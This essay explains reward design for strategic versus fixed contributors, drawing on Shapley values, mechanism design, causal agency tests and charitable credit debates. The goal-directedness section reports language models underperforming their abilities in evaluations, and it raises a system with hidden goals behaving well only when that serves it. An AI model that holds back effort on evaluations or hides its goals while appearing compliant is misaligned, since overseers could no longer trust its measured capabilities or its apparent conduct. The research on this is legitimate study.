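# Rewarding contributors who respond to incentives and contributors treated as part of the environment

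## What it means to treat a contributor as strategic or as fixed

When several people, organisations or programs produce something together, whoever hands out the rewards has to decide how much each should get, partly by considering how they will react. Some contributors will work harder, stay away or switch to something else when the rewards change, while others will act the same regardless and can be treated as part of the environment. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers all have to decide whether to treat a contributor as strategic or fixed, in problems ranging from charity funding to training language models. That decision affects what everyone gets and what they then do.

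A delivery firm wants its parcels to arrive by noon. A courier rides the round, a dispatcher plans it, and the weather affects how long it takes. All three are *contributors*, meaning anyone or anything whose presence or action changes the result that the firm is rewarding. When the firm introduces a bonus of £2 for each parcel that arrives on time, the courier starts earlier and takes a shorter break. The courier is a *strategic contributor*, one that changes its behaviour when the reward rule changes, in order to gain more. The weather is a *fixed contributor*, one whose behaviour the firm takes as given, as part of the environment in which the courier works. On a given morning, the weather may affect deliveries more than the courier does. A fixed contributor can also vary; for example, the firm can take it as given that it rains one day in three.

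The dispatcher is the hard case, because the firm could put her on either side.

### Four reasons for calling a contributor fixed

The simplest reason to treat a contributor as fixed is that it cannot respond to incentives. If the "dispatcher" is really a printed timetable, for example, no bonus can change it.

A second possibility is that she has already decided. She planned today's round last night, the courier has left, and a bonus the firm announces this morning comes too late to change it. Only today's round is fixed in this way. Tomorrow's plan is still a *live decision*, meaning one that others' choices or the reward rule can still change. Today's plan was also a live decision if she expected the bonus when she made it. Charity funders disagree about how much of another funder's commitment is settled in this way when the same funders meet every year.

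A contributor might also act the same at any pay. Suppose she takes pride in her rounds and will plan tomorrow's as well as she can, with or without a bonus. She has not made the decision yet, but the reward rule will not affect it. This is a claim about her motives, which the firm cannot see, so the firm would have to vary her pay and check whether her plans change to test it.

The last reason to treat her as fixed is that she adapts too slowly to change her work before the bonus ends. She could learn a new district and plan far better rounds there, but it would take a year of effort. The firm can ignore this if the bonus runs for two weeks but not if it is permanent, so the same person can be fixed over a short period and strategic over a long one.

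The firm may also hold a habit fixed rather than an action. Suppose the dispatcher always gives the longest round to the courier who arrives first. Her pay doesn't affect this habit, but the couriers' order of arrival determines who gets the longest round, so a courier who wants short rounds will learn to arrive second. The firm can safely treat the dispatcher as part of the environment as long as it includes her whole habit, not just her plan for this morning.

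### Other meanings of "non-strategic"

Other work in this field uses these words in different senses. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, report that most authors call an agent strategic if it maximises its own gain given explicit beliefs about what the other agents will do, and nonstrategic if it follows a fixed and known rule, often truth-telling. They also note a looser usage in which an agent is strategic if it pays any attention to the effects of its own actions. Their own definition has two parts. The agent's choices must show at least some concern for its own payoffs, and it must behave differently in some pair of situations that differ only in the *other* agents' payoffs. A courier who rides faster for £2 without considering anyone else's incentives fails the second part.

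A contributor can ignore what others do and still respond to money. In *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023) study parties that each collect data and train a statistical model together. Each party weighs the model's accuracy on its own population against the cost of its samples. They call a party non-strategic if it makes this trade-off as though nobody else were contributing, and strategic if it takes the others' choices into account.

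In the simplest case Huang and colleagues consider, there is a single quantity to estimate and accuracy is measured logarithmically. A party that collects w samples alone, at a cost of c each, gains log w − cw, which is highest at w = 1/c. If c is 0.01, it collects 100 samples. If another party supplies 60 samples, a strategic party cuts its own collection to 40, while a non-strategic one still collects 100. But if a subsidy halves the cost, the non-strategic party collects 200, so the subsidy's designer should treat it as strategic. Huang and colleagues later also use "non-strategic" for parties that follow the platform operator's instructions, and those are much closer to being fixed.

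### Measuring what each contributor adds

Game theorists write v(S) for the value that a group S of contributors can produce by itself, and N for the group of all contributors. The value of an empty group is zero. The *marginal contribution* of contributor i is the value of the result with i minus its value without i, the others held as they are:

mᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Marginal contribution, the obvious measure, gives odd results when contributors' effects depend on one another. *Shapley values*, Sempere's essay on measuring charitable impact, describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good. The project fails if either donor withdraws, so each has a marginal contribution of 15, and their contributions add up to 30 units when only 15 exist. The measure can also undercount, as it does with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz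 each worked it out, and either would have done so without the other, so each has a marginal contribution of zero.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids both results by averaging. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put it in the form that is easiest to calculate with. Line the contributors up in a random order, with every order equally likely, let them join one at a time, and note how much each adds to the value of those who came before. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives it as a sum over all the groups S to which i belongs:

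φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (|N| − |S|)! / |N|!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here |S| is the number of members of S. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the other members of S arrive before i, and the second bracket is what i adds on arriving.

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to v(N).
- Two contributors who add the same to every group get the same.
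- A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- The division of two separate results, taken together, equals the sum of their separate divisions.

Serrano also describes a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, which replaces the last two conditions with the requirement that a contributor's payment depend only on what that contributor adds to each group.

These conditions don't concern incentives. Serrano explains that this branch of game theory assumes that groups form and that each can achieve a certain value, and leaves out the choices behind those values. One could calculate a Shapley value even for the weather, which doesn't respond to payment. The designer therefore needs outside information to tell whether a contributor would respond to being paid.

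There is a simple way to bring it in. Let F be the set of contributors that the designer takes as fixed. Moving them into the environment means giving every group S of the *remaining* contributors a new value:

v′(S) = v(S ∪ F) − v(F)

The first term is the value that S and the fixed contributors F produce together. The second subtracts what F would have produced alone, since the remaining contributors did not contribute to that. The designer then computes Shapley values from v′ and divides only v(N) − v(F). Game theorists have used this construction for other purposes. *The Intermediate Set and Limiting Superdifferential for Coalition Games* (2015) attributes it to Branzei and colleagues, who called it a marginal game. Equivalently, the ordinary Shapley value averages marginal contributions over every order of arrival, and fixing F keeps only the orders in which all of F arrive first.

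### One example, worked twice

Suppose A and B can each work on a project worth 100. In the first version they are *complements*, meaning the project needs both and either alone produces nothing. Whoever arrives first adds 0 and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each gets 50 on average over the two orders. If B is treated as fixed, A gets all 100, because B alone produces 0 and v′(A) = 100 − 0. A designer who tries to pay both of them their marginal contributions needs 200, twice what the project is worth.

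In the second version they are *substitutes*, and the project yields 100 whether one of them works or both do. Whoever arrives first adds 100 and the other adds 0, so each again averages 50. With B fixed, v′(A) = 100 − 100 = 0, so A gets nothing. B's marginal contribution is also zero when A is fixed, so a designer who pays by marginal contribution pays neither of them, although the project yields 100.

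| | Either alone | Both | Shapley values | B fixed | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0 | 100 | A 50, B 50 | A 100 | A 100, B 100 |
| Substitutes | 100 | 100 | A 50, B 50 | A 0 | A 0, B 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows. The difference comes entirely from the decision about B, which changes A's pay from 50 to 100 in one case and from 50 to 0 in the other.

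The same pattern holds for larger groups. *On the Convexity of Independent Set Games* (2019) gives the standard definitions. A game is convex if a contributor never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it, and concave if a contributor never adds more. Games are convex when contributors complement one another and concave when they substitute for one another. Fixing F puts those contributors ahead of everyone else in the line, so it never lowers the remaining contributors' pay in a convex game and never raises it in a concave one. If contributors neither help nor replace one another, fixing F doesn't change the others' pay.

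Many real cases include both strategic and fixed contributors. In a market that Shapley analysed, some people own a left glove and others a right glove, and a pair sells for $1. With one owner of each kind, both get 50 cents. With one left glove and two right gloves, the left-glove owner gets about 67 cents and each right-glove owner about 17. If one right-glove owner has irrevocably contributed her glove, a designer can treat her as fixed. Applying the same rule to the other two owners then gives the whole dollar to the left-glove owner, whose glove complements hers, and nothing to the other right-glove owner, whose glove is a substitute for hers.

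### Credit and reward

So far the numbers could serve as credit, which records who mattered, or as reward, which is meant to change what people do. *Credit assignment*, the general name for dividing a joint result among the contributors or decisions that produced it, can have either purpose. The Shapley value gives Newton and Leibniz each half the credit for calculus, which is reasonable for a history of mathematics, but no payment could now change what either of them does. Likewise, the delivery firm can attribute thirty late parcels to snow, even though a fine would have no effect on the snow.

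A scheme that rewards contributors well can be a poor record of what each of them did. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) shows that in a risky research project, an unequal split of the payoff between the collaborator who makes the breakthrough and the others can bring out the efficient amount of effort, even if the collaborators cannot observe how hard the others work. If a contract cannot single out the winner, dividing the payoff according to each person's effort at the moment of the breakthrough also works. The scheme does not need information about how hard each person worked in the years before, which a historian of the project would want.

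Outside of models, the two treatments are hard to separate. *Collective credit allocation in science* (2014) describes how the scientific community, rather than the coauthors or the order of their names, decides who gets credit for a joint paper, and how assessments of a scientist's impact then affect hiring, funding and promotion. A scientist who knows this has a reason to choose projects and coauthors with credit in mind, so the record of credit acts as a reward even if no one intended it to.

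### The two errors

A designer who uses rewards to change behaviour can misjudge a contributor in two ways, and the example of A and B shows the consequences of each mistake.

One error is to treat a strategic contributor as fixed. Suppose B's work costs B 20, and B won't do it unpaid. If the contributors are complements, so that the project needs both, a designer who counts on B promises the whole 100 to A and nothing to B. B doesn't work, the project fails, and any effort A put in is wasted. If they are substitutes, so that either one is enough, the designer expects B to work anyway and offers nothing to either. Neither works, and the designer loses a result worth 100 that B would have delivered for a little over 20.

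The opposite error is to treat a fixed contributor as strategic, and so to pay for a response that would not have come or was not needed. Suppose B is now certain to work at any pay, but the designer believes that A and B are both deciding whether to work, and offers 50 to each. The 50 offered to B is wasted, and the scheme also distorts what A does. With complements, if A's work costs 60, A declines, and a project that would have produced 100 for 60 of A's effort does not happen. With substitutes, if A's work costs 30, A accepts and duplicates what B would have done anyway.

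### Mechanism design and reinforcement learning

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that assumes contributors respond to incentives. A *mechanism* is a rule, such as an auction, that turns what participants report or do into decisions and payments. To judge it, the designer looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of behaviours in which no participant would gain by changing only its own. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) applied this approach to computer science, where participants may follow their own interest instead of the algorithm. The designer therefore has to ensure in advance that following the algorithm is in their interest. The data-collecting parties of Huang and colleagues are an example. If two parties can collect exactly the same data and everyone receives the same model, then in equilibrium the one with higher costs collects nothing and relies on the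 other's data. To prevent this, the platform gives each party a quota and returns a less accurate model to any party that falls short, with the loss of accuracy set to cancel out the collection cost it saved. In the only equilibrium, every party meets its quota and none receives a degraded model. If the parties simply followed instructions, the platform would only need to send out the quotas.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. Everything outside the learner counts as its environment. The standard theory assumes that the same action in the same situation always leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. A second learner breaks this assumption, because each time its policy changes, the first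 learner's actions start to have different results. Researchers call this change in the environment *non-stationarity*. The designer can also choose to make a contributor fixed, by letting a model take part in training runs without updating it. Such a *frozen agent* may still react to what other models do during a run, as the dispatcher with her habit reacts to the couriers, but rewards don't change its policy.

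## Testing whether a contributor responds to incentives

A firm can test whether a bonus would lead its dispatcher to plan better rounds by changing the bonus and watching what she does. Asking her would tell the firm less, because she has a reason to say yes. Researchers who study cause and effect have formalized this idea.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

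This definition of an agent is broader than that of a strategic contributor. A dispatcher who takes pride in her rounds would replan them if the council closed a bridge, so she is an agent, even if no bonus would change her plans. To find out whether to treat her as strategic, the firm has to change how her pay depends on her work.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. A rule determines each quantity's value from the quantities that directly affect it, plus chance. An *intervention* replaces one of these rules and leaves the others unchanged, for example by setting a quantity to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes.

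Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's payoff (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The graph is D → X → U. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

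pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30, so it goes right.

This graph doesn't show whether the mouse goes right because of the cheese or would go right anyway. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second node for each quantity, called a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that produces it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, p, the mechanism of U is the usual place of the cheese, q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Arrows between mechanisms show which rules change in response to others.

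The mouse can only respond to a change it knows about. If a researcher moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse will follow its old habits. To change a mechanism, the researcher has to move the cheese in every trial and wait until the mouse has learned the new pattern.

### How the algorithm labels each variable

The procedure sorts the quantities into decisions, *utilities* (what an agent tries to increase), and chance variables (everything else). For the mouse, it works as follows.

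1. **Find which rules respond to which.** The researcher holds everything else fixed and changes q from 0.9 to 0.1. Going right now wins the cheese only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to left, and the researcher draws an arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 also makes the mouse switch, so there is an arrow from the ice as well.
2. **Check what matters for its own sake.** The researcher disconnects a quantity from everything it affects and repeats the first step. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice. Its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The payoff U affects nothing further, so there is nothing to disconnect and the response to q remains.
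3. **Check that the response depends on consequences.** The researcher disconnects the choice from its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chose. The mouse now has no reason to respond to q, and the response disappears.
4. **Label the variables.** An arrow that passes both checks is *terminal*. The quantity whose rule it starts from is a utility, and the one whose rule it points to is a decision. Here the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese rule to the decision rule, so U is a utility, D is a decision and X is chance. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

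Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct labels under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy, that they don't switch between equally good policies without a reason, and that the researcher can change any rule in any way. Real contributors will satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

### A courier, a thermostat and the traffic

In the delivery firm, the bonus is part of the mechanism of pay, because it determines how pay depends on parcels arriving by noon. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the bonus affects when the courier leaves, the depot's thermostat, or the traffic.

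The test starts with last year's records, when the bonus was paid only in December. That month the courier left at 7:40 on average instead of 8:05, the heating ran for seven hours a day instead of three, and traffic slowed from 21 km/h to 16. Traffic slowed because roads are busy in December, not because of the bonus. The time of year could also explain the early starts, because the courier had more parcels to deliver.

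The courier could also respond to the bonus without the records showing it. If the firm had paid the bonus only on Mondays, when he tends to leave late, and the bonus had made him leave at his usual time, his departure times would have been the same on paid and unpaid days.

Watching a contributor for longer wouldn't settle whether it responds to incentives. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic result about inferring rewards from behaviour: any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. An observer who only watches needs some further principle to choose between that explanation and the others.

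So over twelve weeks the firm uses each of three rules for four weeks, in random order, and announces the rule before each week starts. The first pays no bonus. The second pays £2 for each parcel that arrives on time. The third pays £300 however many parcels arrive on time, which is what the courier would earn for 150 on-time parcels under the second rule.

| Average over four weeks | No bonus | £2 per on-time parcel | £300 flat |
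|---|---|---|---|
| Courier leaves | 8:05 | 7:40 | 8:05 |
| Heating per day | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Heating comes on below | 18 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| Traffic speed | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | 20 km/h |

Because the firm chose the weeks at random, the season could explain a difference only by chance, and a real firm would reduce that chance by including more weeks or more couriers. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) uses randomised interventions in the same way to measure how a system and its environment affect each other. The reasoning is sound only if the experiment changes nothing else.

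The traffic didn't respond to the per-parcel bonus. The bonus did cause 0.3 hours of extra heating, because the courier opened the loading door earlier and let the cold in. But the thermostat followed the same rule every week, turning the heating on below 18 °C. If the firm had held the depot's temperature steady, there would have been no extra heating. The firm can treat the thermostat as fixed as long as it accounts for the whole rule. The same applies to the dispatcher's habit of giving the longest round to whoever arrives first.

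The courier left earlier when doing so earned him money. When he instead received the same amount as a flat payment that didn't depend on his departure time, as in the third step with the mouse, he went back to leaving at 8:05. He had been leaving early because of the payment for it, so he is a strategic contributor.

### What the test can miss

A change that is too small may produce no response. If the researcher lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still gets the mouse the cheese 55% of the time, so it carries on as before. Suppose, similarly, that a courier who starts early delivers 30 more parcels on time each week, but wants at least £40 a week for the lost sleep. A bonus of £1 per on-time parcel would earn him only £30 more for starting early, so he would ignore it, and a firm that tested only that amount would wrongly conclude that his behaviour was fixed. With a bonus of £2, he would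 earn £60 more and start early.

The result of the test also depends on the period it covers. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater rewired to cool the room. The existing thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy, like a frozen language model, doesn't adapt to a new reward, but the training process would have produced a different policy. A designer who pays by results should therefore find out whether anyone will retrain the program before the scheme ends.

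Contributors who share a goal are hard to tell apart. When Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithm to a human and a robot with the same utility, it attributed all the decisions to a single agent. In another of their examples, one agent's choice directly affects only the other agent's payoff, and the algorithm mislabels that choice as chance. The agent can still affect its own payoff through the other's reaction, but the algorithm's assumptions rule out such strategies. Both situations are common among people who work together, so a designer shouldn't rely on the algorithm's labels alone to count strategic contributors.

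A test is also a reward rule. If the dispatcher learns that the firm will offer a permanent bonus only to people whose work improves with one, she has a reason to plan worse rounds in the weeks without a bonus. The firm would then see a large response, even though she might have planned equally good rounds without any bonus. The firm can reduce this problem by not basing a person's later pay on their behavior in the trial, but then it has to use the results for something else, such as setting pay for new staff.

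The firm often can't run a test. It may have only one chance to pay a contributor, or the contributor may be another organisation whose pay the firm doesn't control.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, mostly in language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) mainly criticises a definition that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, under which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it optimises for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for it. An experimenter could deal with that case by adding cheese.

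Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's move, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The delivery firm has a similar problem if it pays all its staff a bonus at once, because the courier may be reacting to the dispatcher's new plans instead of his own bonus. The algorithm separates these two causes by holding the dispatcher's behaviour fixed, which is easy in a simulation but hard to do in a real depot.

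A contributor may also fail to respond because it is unable to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from willingness by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 14 cm on average, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If its towers actually average 17 cm, it scores 3/4, because it gained 3 of the 4 cm available above random choice. To estimate the full-ability height, Everitt and colleagues had each model measure a block with a noisy instrument as a separate task, then simulated how well it would build if it measured equally carefully during the full task.

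Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most were not fully goal-directed. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each once. The researchers also varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its estimated ability. Changing the instructions is a kind of intervention on motivation, although it didn't change what the model stood to gain.

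A contributor can respond to something that looks like a reward without responding to its payoff. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. A designer who added a bonus and saw this model change course would need the equivalent of the flat £300 to tell whether the payoff had caused the change.

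Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough, partly because a system with other goals might behave well whenever that serves those goals. In setting rewards, this matters most when the contributor could tell a trial from the real scheme.

Pursuing a goal strongly can make a contributor less responsive to pay. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates AI systems on five aspects of intention drawn from American case law and philosophy. One aspect, purpose, includes keeping to a goal when someone tries to redirect the system. A system that scored highly on this aspect might keep to its goal despite a new bonus, like the dispatcher who takes pride in her rounds.

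### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can't say whether a system has agency without first deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider when asking whether the system is the source of its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C could be described as having the goal of 20 °C.

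Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this and illustrate it with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct reading or doesn't. If a researcher includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading, the algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and the correctness as the utility. It labels the thermometer as the decision if the researcher leaves out the blueprint, and as the utility if the researcher leaves out the correctness of the reading.

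The same thing could mislead the delivery firm. Suppose the bonus for all staff leads the dispatcher to finish her plans sooner, and the courier leaves earlier only because he gets his list earlier. If the firm's model leaves out the dispatcher, the courier will appear to be responding to his bonus, and the firm will keep paying him for her response.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to treating agency as relative, because this would make it a feature of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes looking for agency in how a system processes information instead. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from Kenton and colleagues' causal definition but also requires that a system can represent how actions lead to outcomes.

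A designer of rewards can leave this dispute open. The scheme already settles most of the choices: who receives the money, what it depends on and how long it lasts. There is a definite answer to whether the courier leaves earlier under this bonus over these months, even if there is none to whether he is an agent in general. The designer still has to choose which other contributors to include, and could choose wrongly.

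### Assuming that everyone is self-interested

A designer who can't test whether contributors respond to incentives can assume the worst, that they all act only for private gain. The philosopher David Hume endorsed this maxim for designing a government in his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), writing that "every man ought to be supposed a knave." The government should then be arranged so that private gain leads each person to serve the public. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim.

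Hume admitted that it was odd for a maxim to be "true in politics" but "false in fact", since many people are honest. He gave two reasons for keeping it. First, people behave worse in groups, because honour restrains them less when their own party will approve of whatever helps it. Second, assemblies decide by majority, so if 51 of 100 members follow their own interest, the assembly acts as though all 100 did.

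The best argument for the maxim is that the designer doesn't have to work out who is honest. Rules that make it worthwhile for a self-interested person to do the right thing will usually work for an honest person too. The main argument against it is that a designer who assumes everyone needs an incentive will pay for work that people would have done anyway. Payment can also change how unpaid workers behave.

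Hume's own example doesn't quite follow the maxim either, because the constitution he was defending depended partly on members of the House of Commons who were not knaves. The Commons could have taken all power for itself by refusing to fund the Crown, and Hume explained its restraint mainly by the offices the Crown could give to individual members. But he added that the Crown also needed the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

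### Altruistic, rational and Byzantine computers

Self-interest isn't the worst case, because a designer can predict what self-interested people will do. Broken or malicious contributors are less predictable. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, faced both problems in designing a backup service in which people store copies of one another's files on their own computers. They divided the computers into three classes:

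- *Altruistic* computers follow the agreed procedure exactly, even when they would gain by departing from it.
- *Rational* computers depart from it if, and only if, they gain by doing so, according to a known measure of costs and benefits.
- *Byzantine* computers may do anything, because they are broken, hacked, malicious or pursuing some unknown goal.

Older designs handled either arbitrary faults or selfishness, but not both. Some tolerated arbitrary faults as long as the number of faulty computers stayed below a limit, but if every owner can save disk space by cheating, every computer may count as faulty. Others allowed for selfishness but could fail if a single computer broke down.

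Aiyer and colleagues assumed that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n computers were Byzantine, meaning they could do anything, and that the rest were rational, with none altruistic. They didn't try to find out which computers were Byzantine. In a group of 30 co-workers, one of the settings they had in mind, up to nine computers could be.

The designers then needed incentives to make the rational computers follow the procedure. Computers sign their messages, so if one promises to store a file and later returns the wrong data, its signed messages prove the misbehaviour. A failure to send a message is harder to prove, so a computer can refuse service to another that doesn't send an expected message, and can impose extra work on one that replies late. Where the procedure allows a choice between two messages, the designers made both take about the same resources to send, so that no computer gains by sending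 the less helpful one.

The model's main advantage is that it uses rewards and penalties for the many computers that respond to them, and spare copies to protect against the few that don't. The designer also doesn't need to prevent every selfish shortcut. Aiyer and colleagues distinguish procedures that every rational computer does best to follow exactly from a wider class of procedures that still work when rational computers depart from them.

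Its main weakness is that the designer must know a lot about the rational class, including its members' costs and benefits and that they won't collude. Aiyer and colleagues count colluding computers as Byzantine, along with any whose owners want something the designer didn't anticipate. They could justify the limit on Byzantine computers because a trusted authority controlled who joined, as a university does with a dormitory. In an open network, one person could exceed the limit by joining under many names.

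## Charities that fund the same project

Charitable funders can rarely test one another the way the delivery firm tested its courier, because no funder sets another's pay. But many projects have several funders, so each funder still has to guess what the others will do. A funder usually compares projects by how much good its own money would do in each, so its method of counting that good acts as a reward rule it has set for itself. If it gets more credit under that method for joining a shared project than for paying for a smaller one alone, it will join.

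Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its funders often count their marginal contribution, which they call *counterfactual impact*. Some of its members have argued for the Shapley value instead. The dispute is largely about which other funders a donor can take as given.

### Sempere's case for sharing credit

In 2019 Sempere argued for the Shapley value by giving Alice and Bob, the two donors from his $2,000 project, another use for their $1,000 each. They can fund that project, P, together and produce 15 units of good, or Alice can fund project Q and Bob can fund project R, which each cost $1,000 and yield 10 units. The separate projects are better because they yield 20 units in total. But each donor's marginal contribution is 15 units to P and only 10 to a separate project, so if both donors maximize their marginal contributions,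 they choose P and produce 5 fewer units. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in P and 10 in a separate project, so donors who compare Shapley values choose the separate projects.

The loss can be much larger with more people. If twenty people are each indispensable to a project worth 100, each can claim the whole 100. They would then pass up twenty separate projects worth 10 each, giving up 200 in total to produce 100.

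Sempere also wanted a measure that doesn't reward waiting. Suppose Alice waits until Bob has paid for his half of P, and then treats his $1,000 as part of the background. She can claim all 15 units, although they paid the same amount. The Shapley value gives them 7.5 each, whoever pays first.

The choice also affects how cost-effective a charity looks. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state with 10 million inhabitants spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the rate to 35%. If the charity treats the government as fixed, it counts all 500,000 extra vaccinations, at $0.20 each. But the reminders achieve nothing without vaccines, so the government gets half the credit for the increase under Shapley values, and the charity is left with 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each.

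### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit had already argued against dividing credit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. Four others are ready to go, and you could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If credit is divided equally, your share for joining is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so if you join them, ten people die needlessly.

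The rule could be repaired by subtracting whatever your joining takes from the others' shares. Each of the other four drops from 25 lives to 20, which cancels out your own 20, so you rightly go elsewhere. Parfit then changes the case so that only four people, including you, could raise the lift, and you could save fifty others alone. Your share of the hundred miners is 25, so under the repaired rule you would still go elsewhere, and fifty more people would die than if you had joined. The rule must therefore also count the 75 lives that your joining adds to the others' shares. But then you and each of the others get credit for all hundred lives, so the total is no longer being divided. Parfit concludes that you should simply compare all the consequences of each act open to you.

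This comparison has to include how other people would react. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), which treats Parfit's argument as decisive, considers an apparent problem in which four rescuers who could each save fifty people alone all join a mission that saves only a hundred, because each claims a hundred lives for joining. If the others would also go elsewhere once you refused, you should refuse, because two hundred people would then be saved. If the others will join whatever you do, you should join too, because refusing would save only your fifty.

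Parfit thought that the effects of what people do together also matter. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither makes a difference, yet both act wrongly because together they kill. He also discussed coordination problems like Alice and Bob's. If Bob is giving to P, Alice does best to give to P as well, since funding Q would leave P unfinished and yield only 10. The same is true of Bob. Each can therefore make the best choice given what the other does, and they can still end up with 15 when they could have had 20. Parfit's answer is that each should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade the group to do it.

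### Donors who have already decided

The philosopher Toby Ord applied Parfit's argument to Sempere's example. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can complete P, which creates 15 units, or fund Q, which creates 10. Her simple Shapley share is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so if she maximizes her share, she funds Q and leaves the world 5 units worse off than if she had completed P.

Ord suggested a hybrid in which donors who have already made a known commitment are treated as part of the environment, and only donors whose decisions are still open share the credit. Bob's $1,000 alone produces nothing, so Alice gets 15 − 0 = 15 for completing P and 10 for funding Q. She therefore completes P. Ord would also treat Bob as part of the environment if he hadn't paid yet but was certain to, whatever Alice did, because he loves P for family reasons.

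One reply to Ord is that a correct Shapley calculation already accounts for commitments. It uses the value each donor could achieve alone. Alice could always fund Q, so hers is 10. Before Bob paid, his was also 10, because he could have funded R. Now it is 0, because his money is committed to an unfinished project. If Alice completes P, she adds 10 when she comes first in the order and 15 when she comes second, for an average of 12.5. If she funds Q, she adds 10 in either order. She therefore completes P, as Ord says she should.

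| How Alice counts, once Bob has paid | Completing P | Funding Q |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Shapley share | 7.5 | 10 |
| Shapley value with Bob's payment locked in | 12.5 | 10 |
| Ord's hybrid | 15 | 10 |

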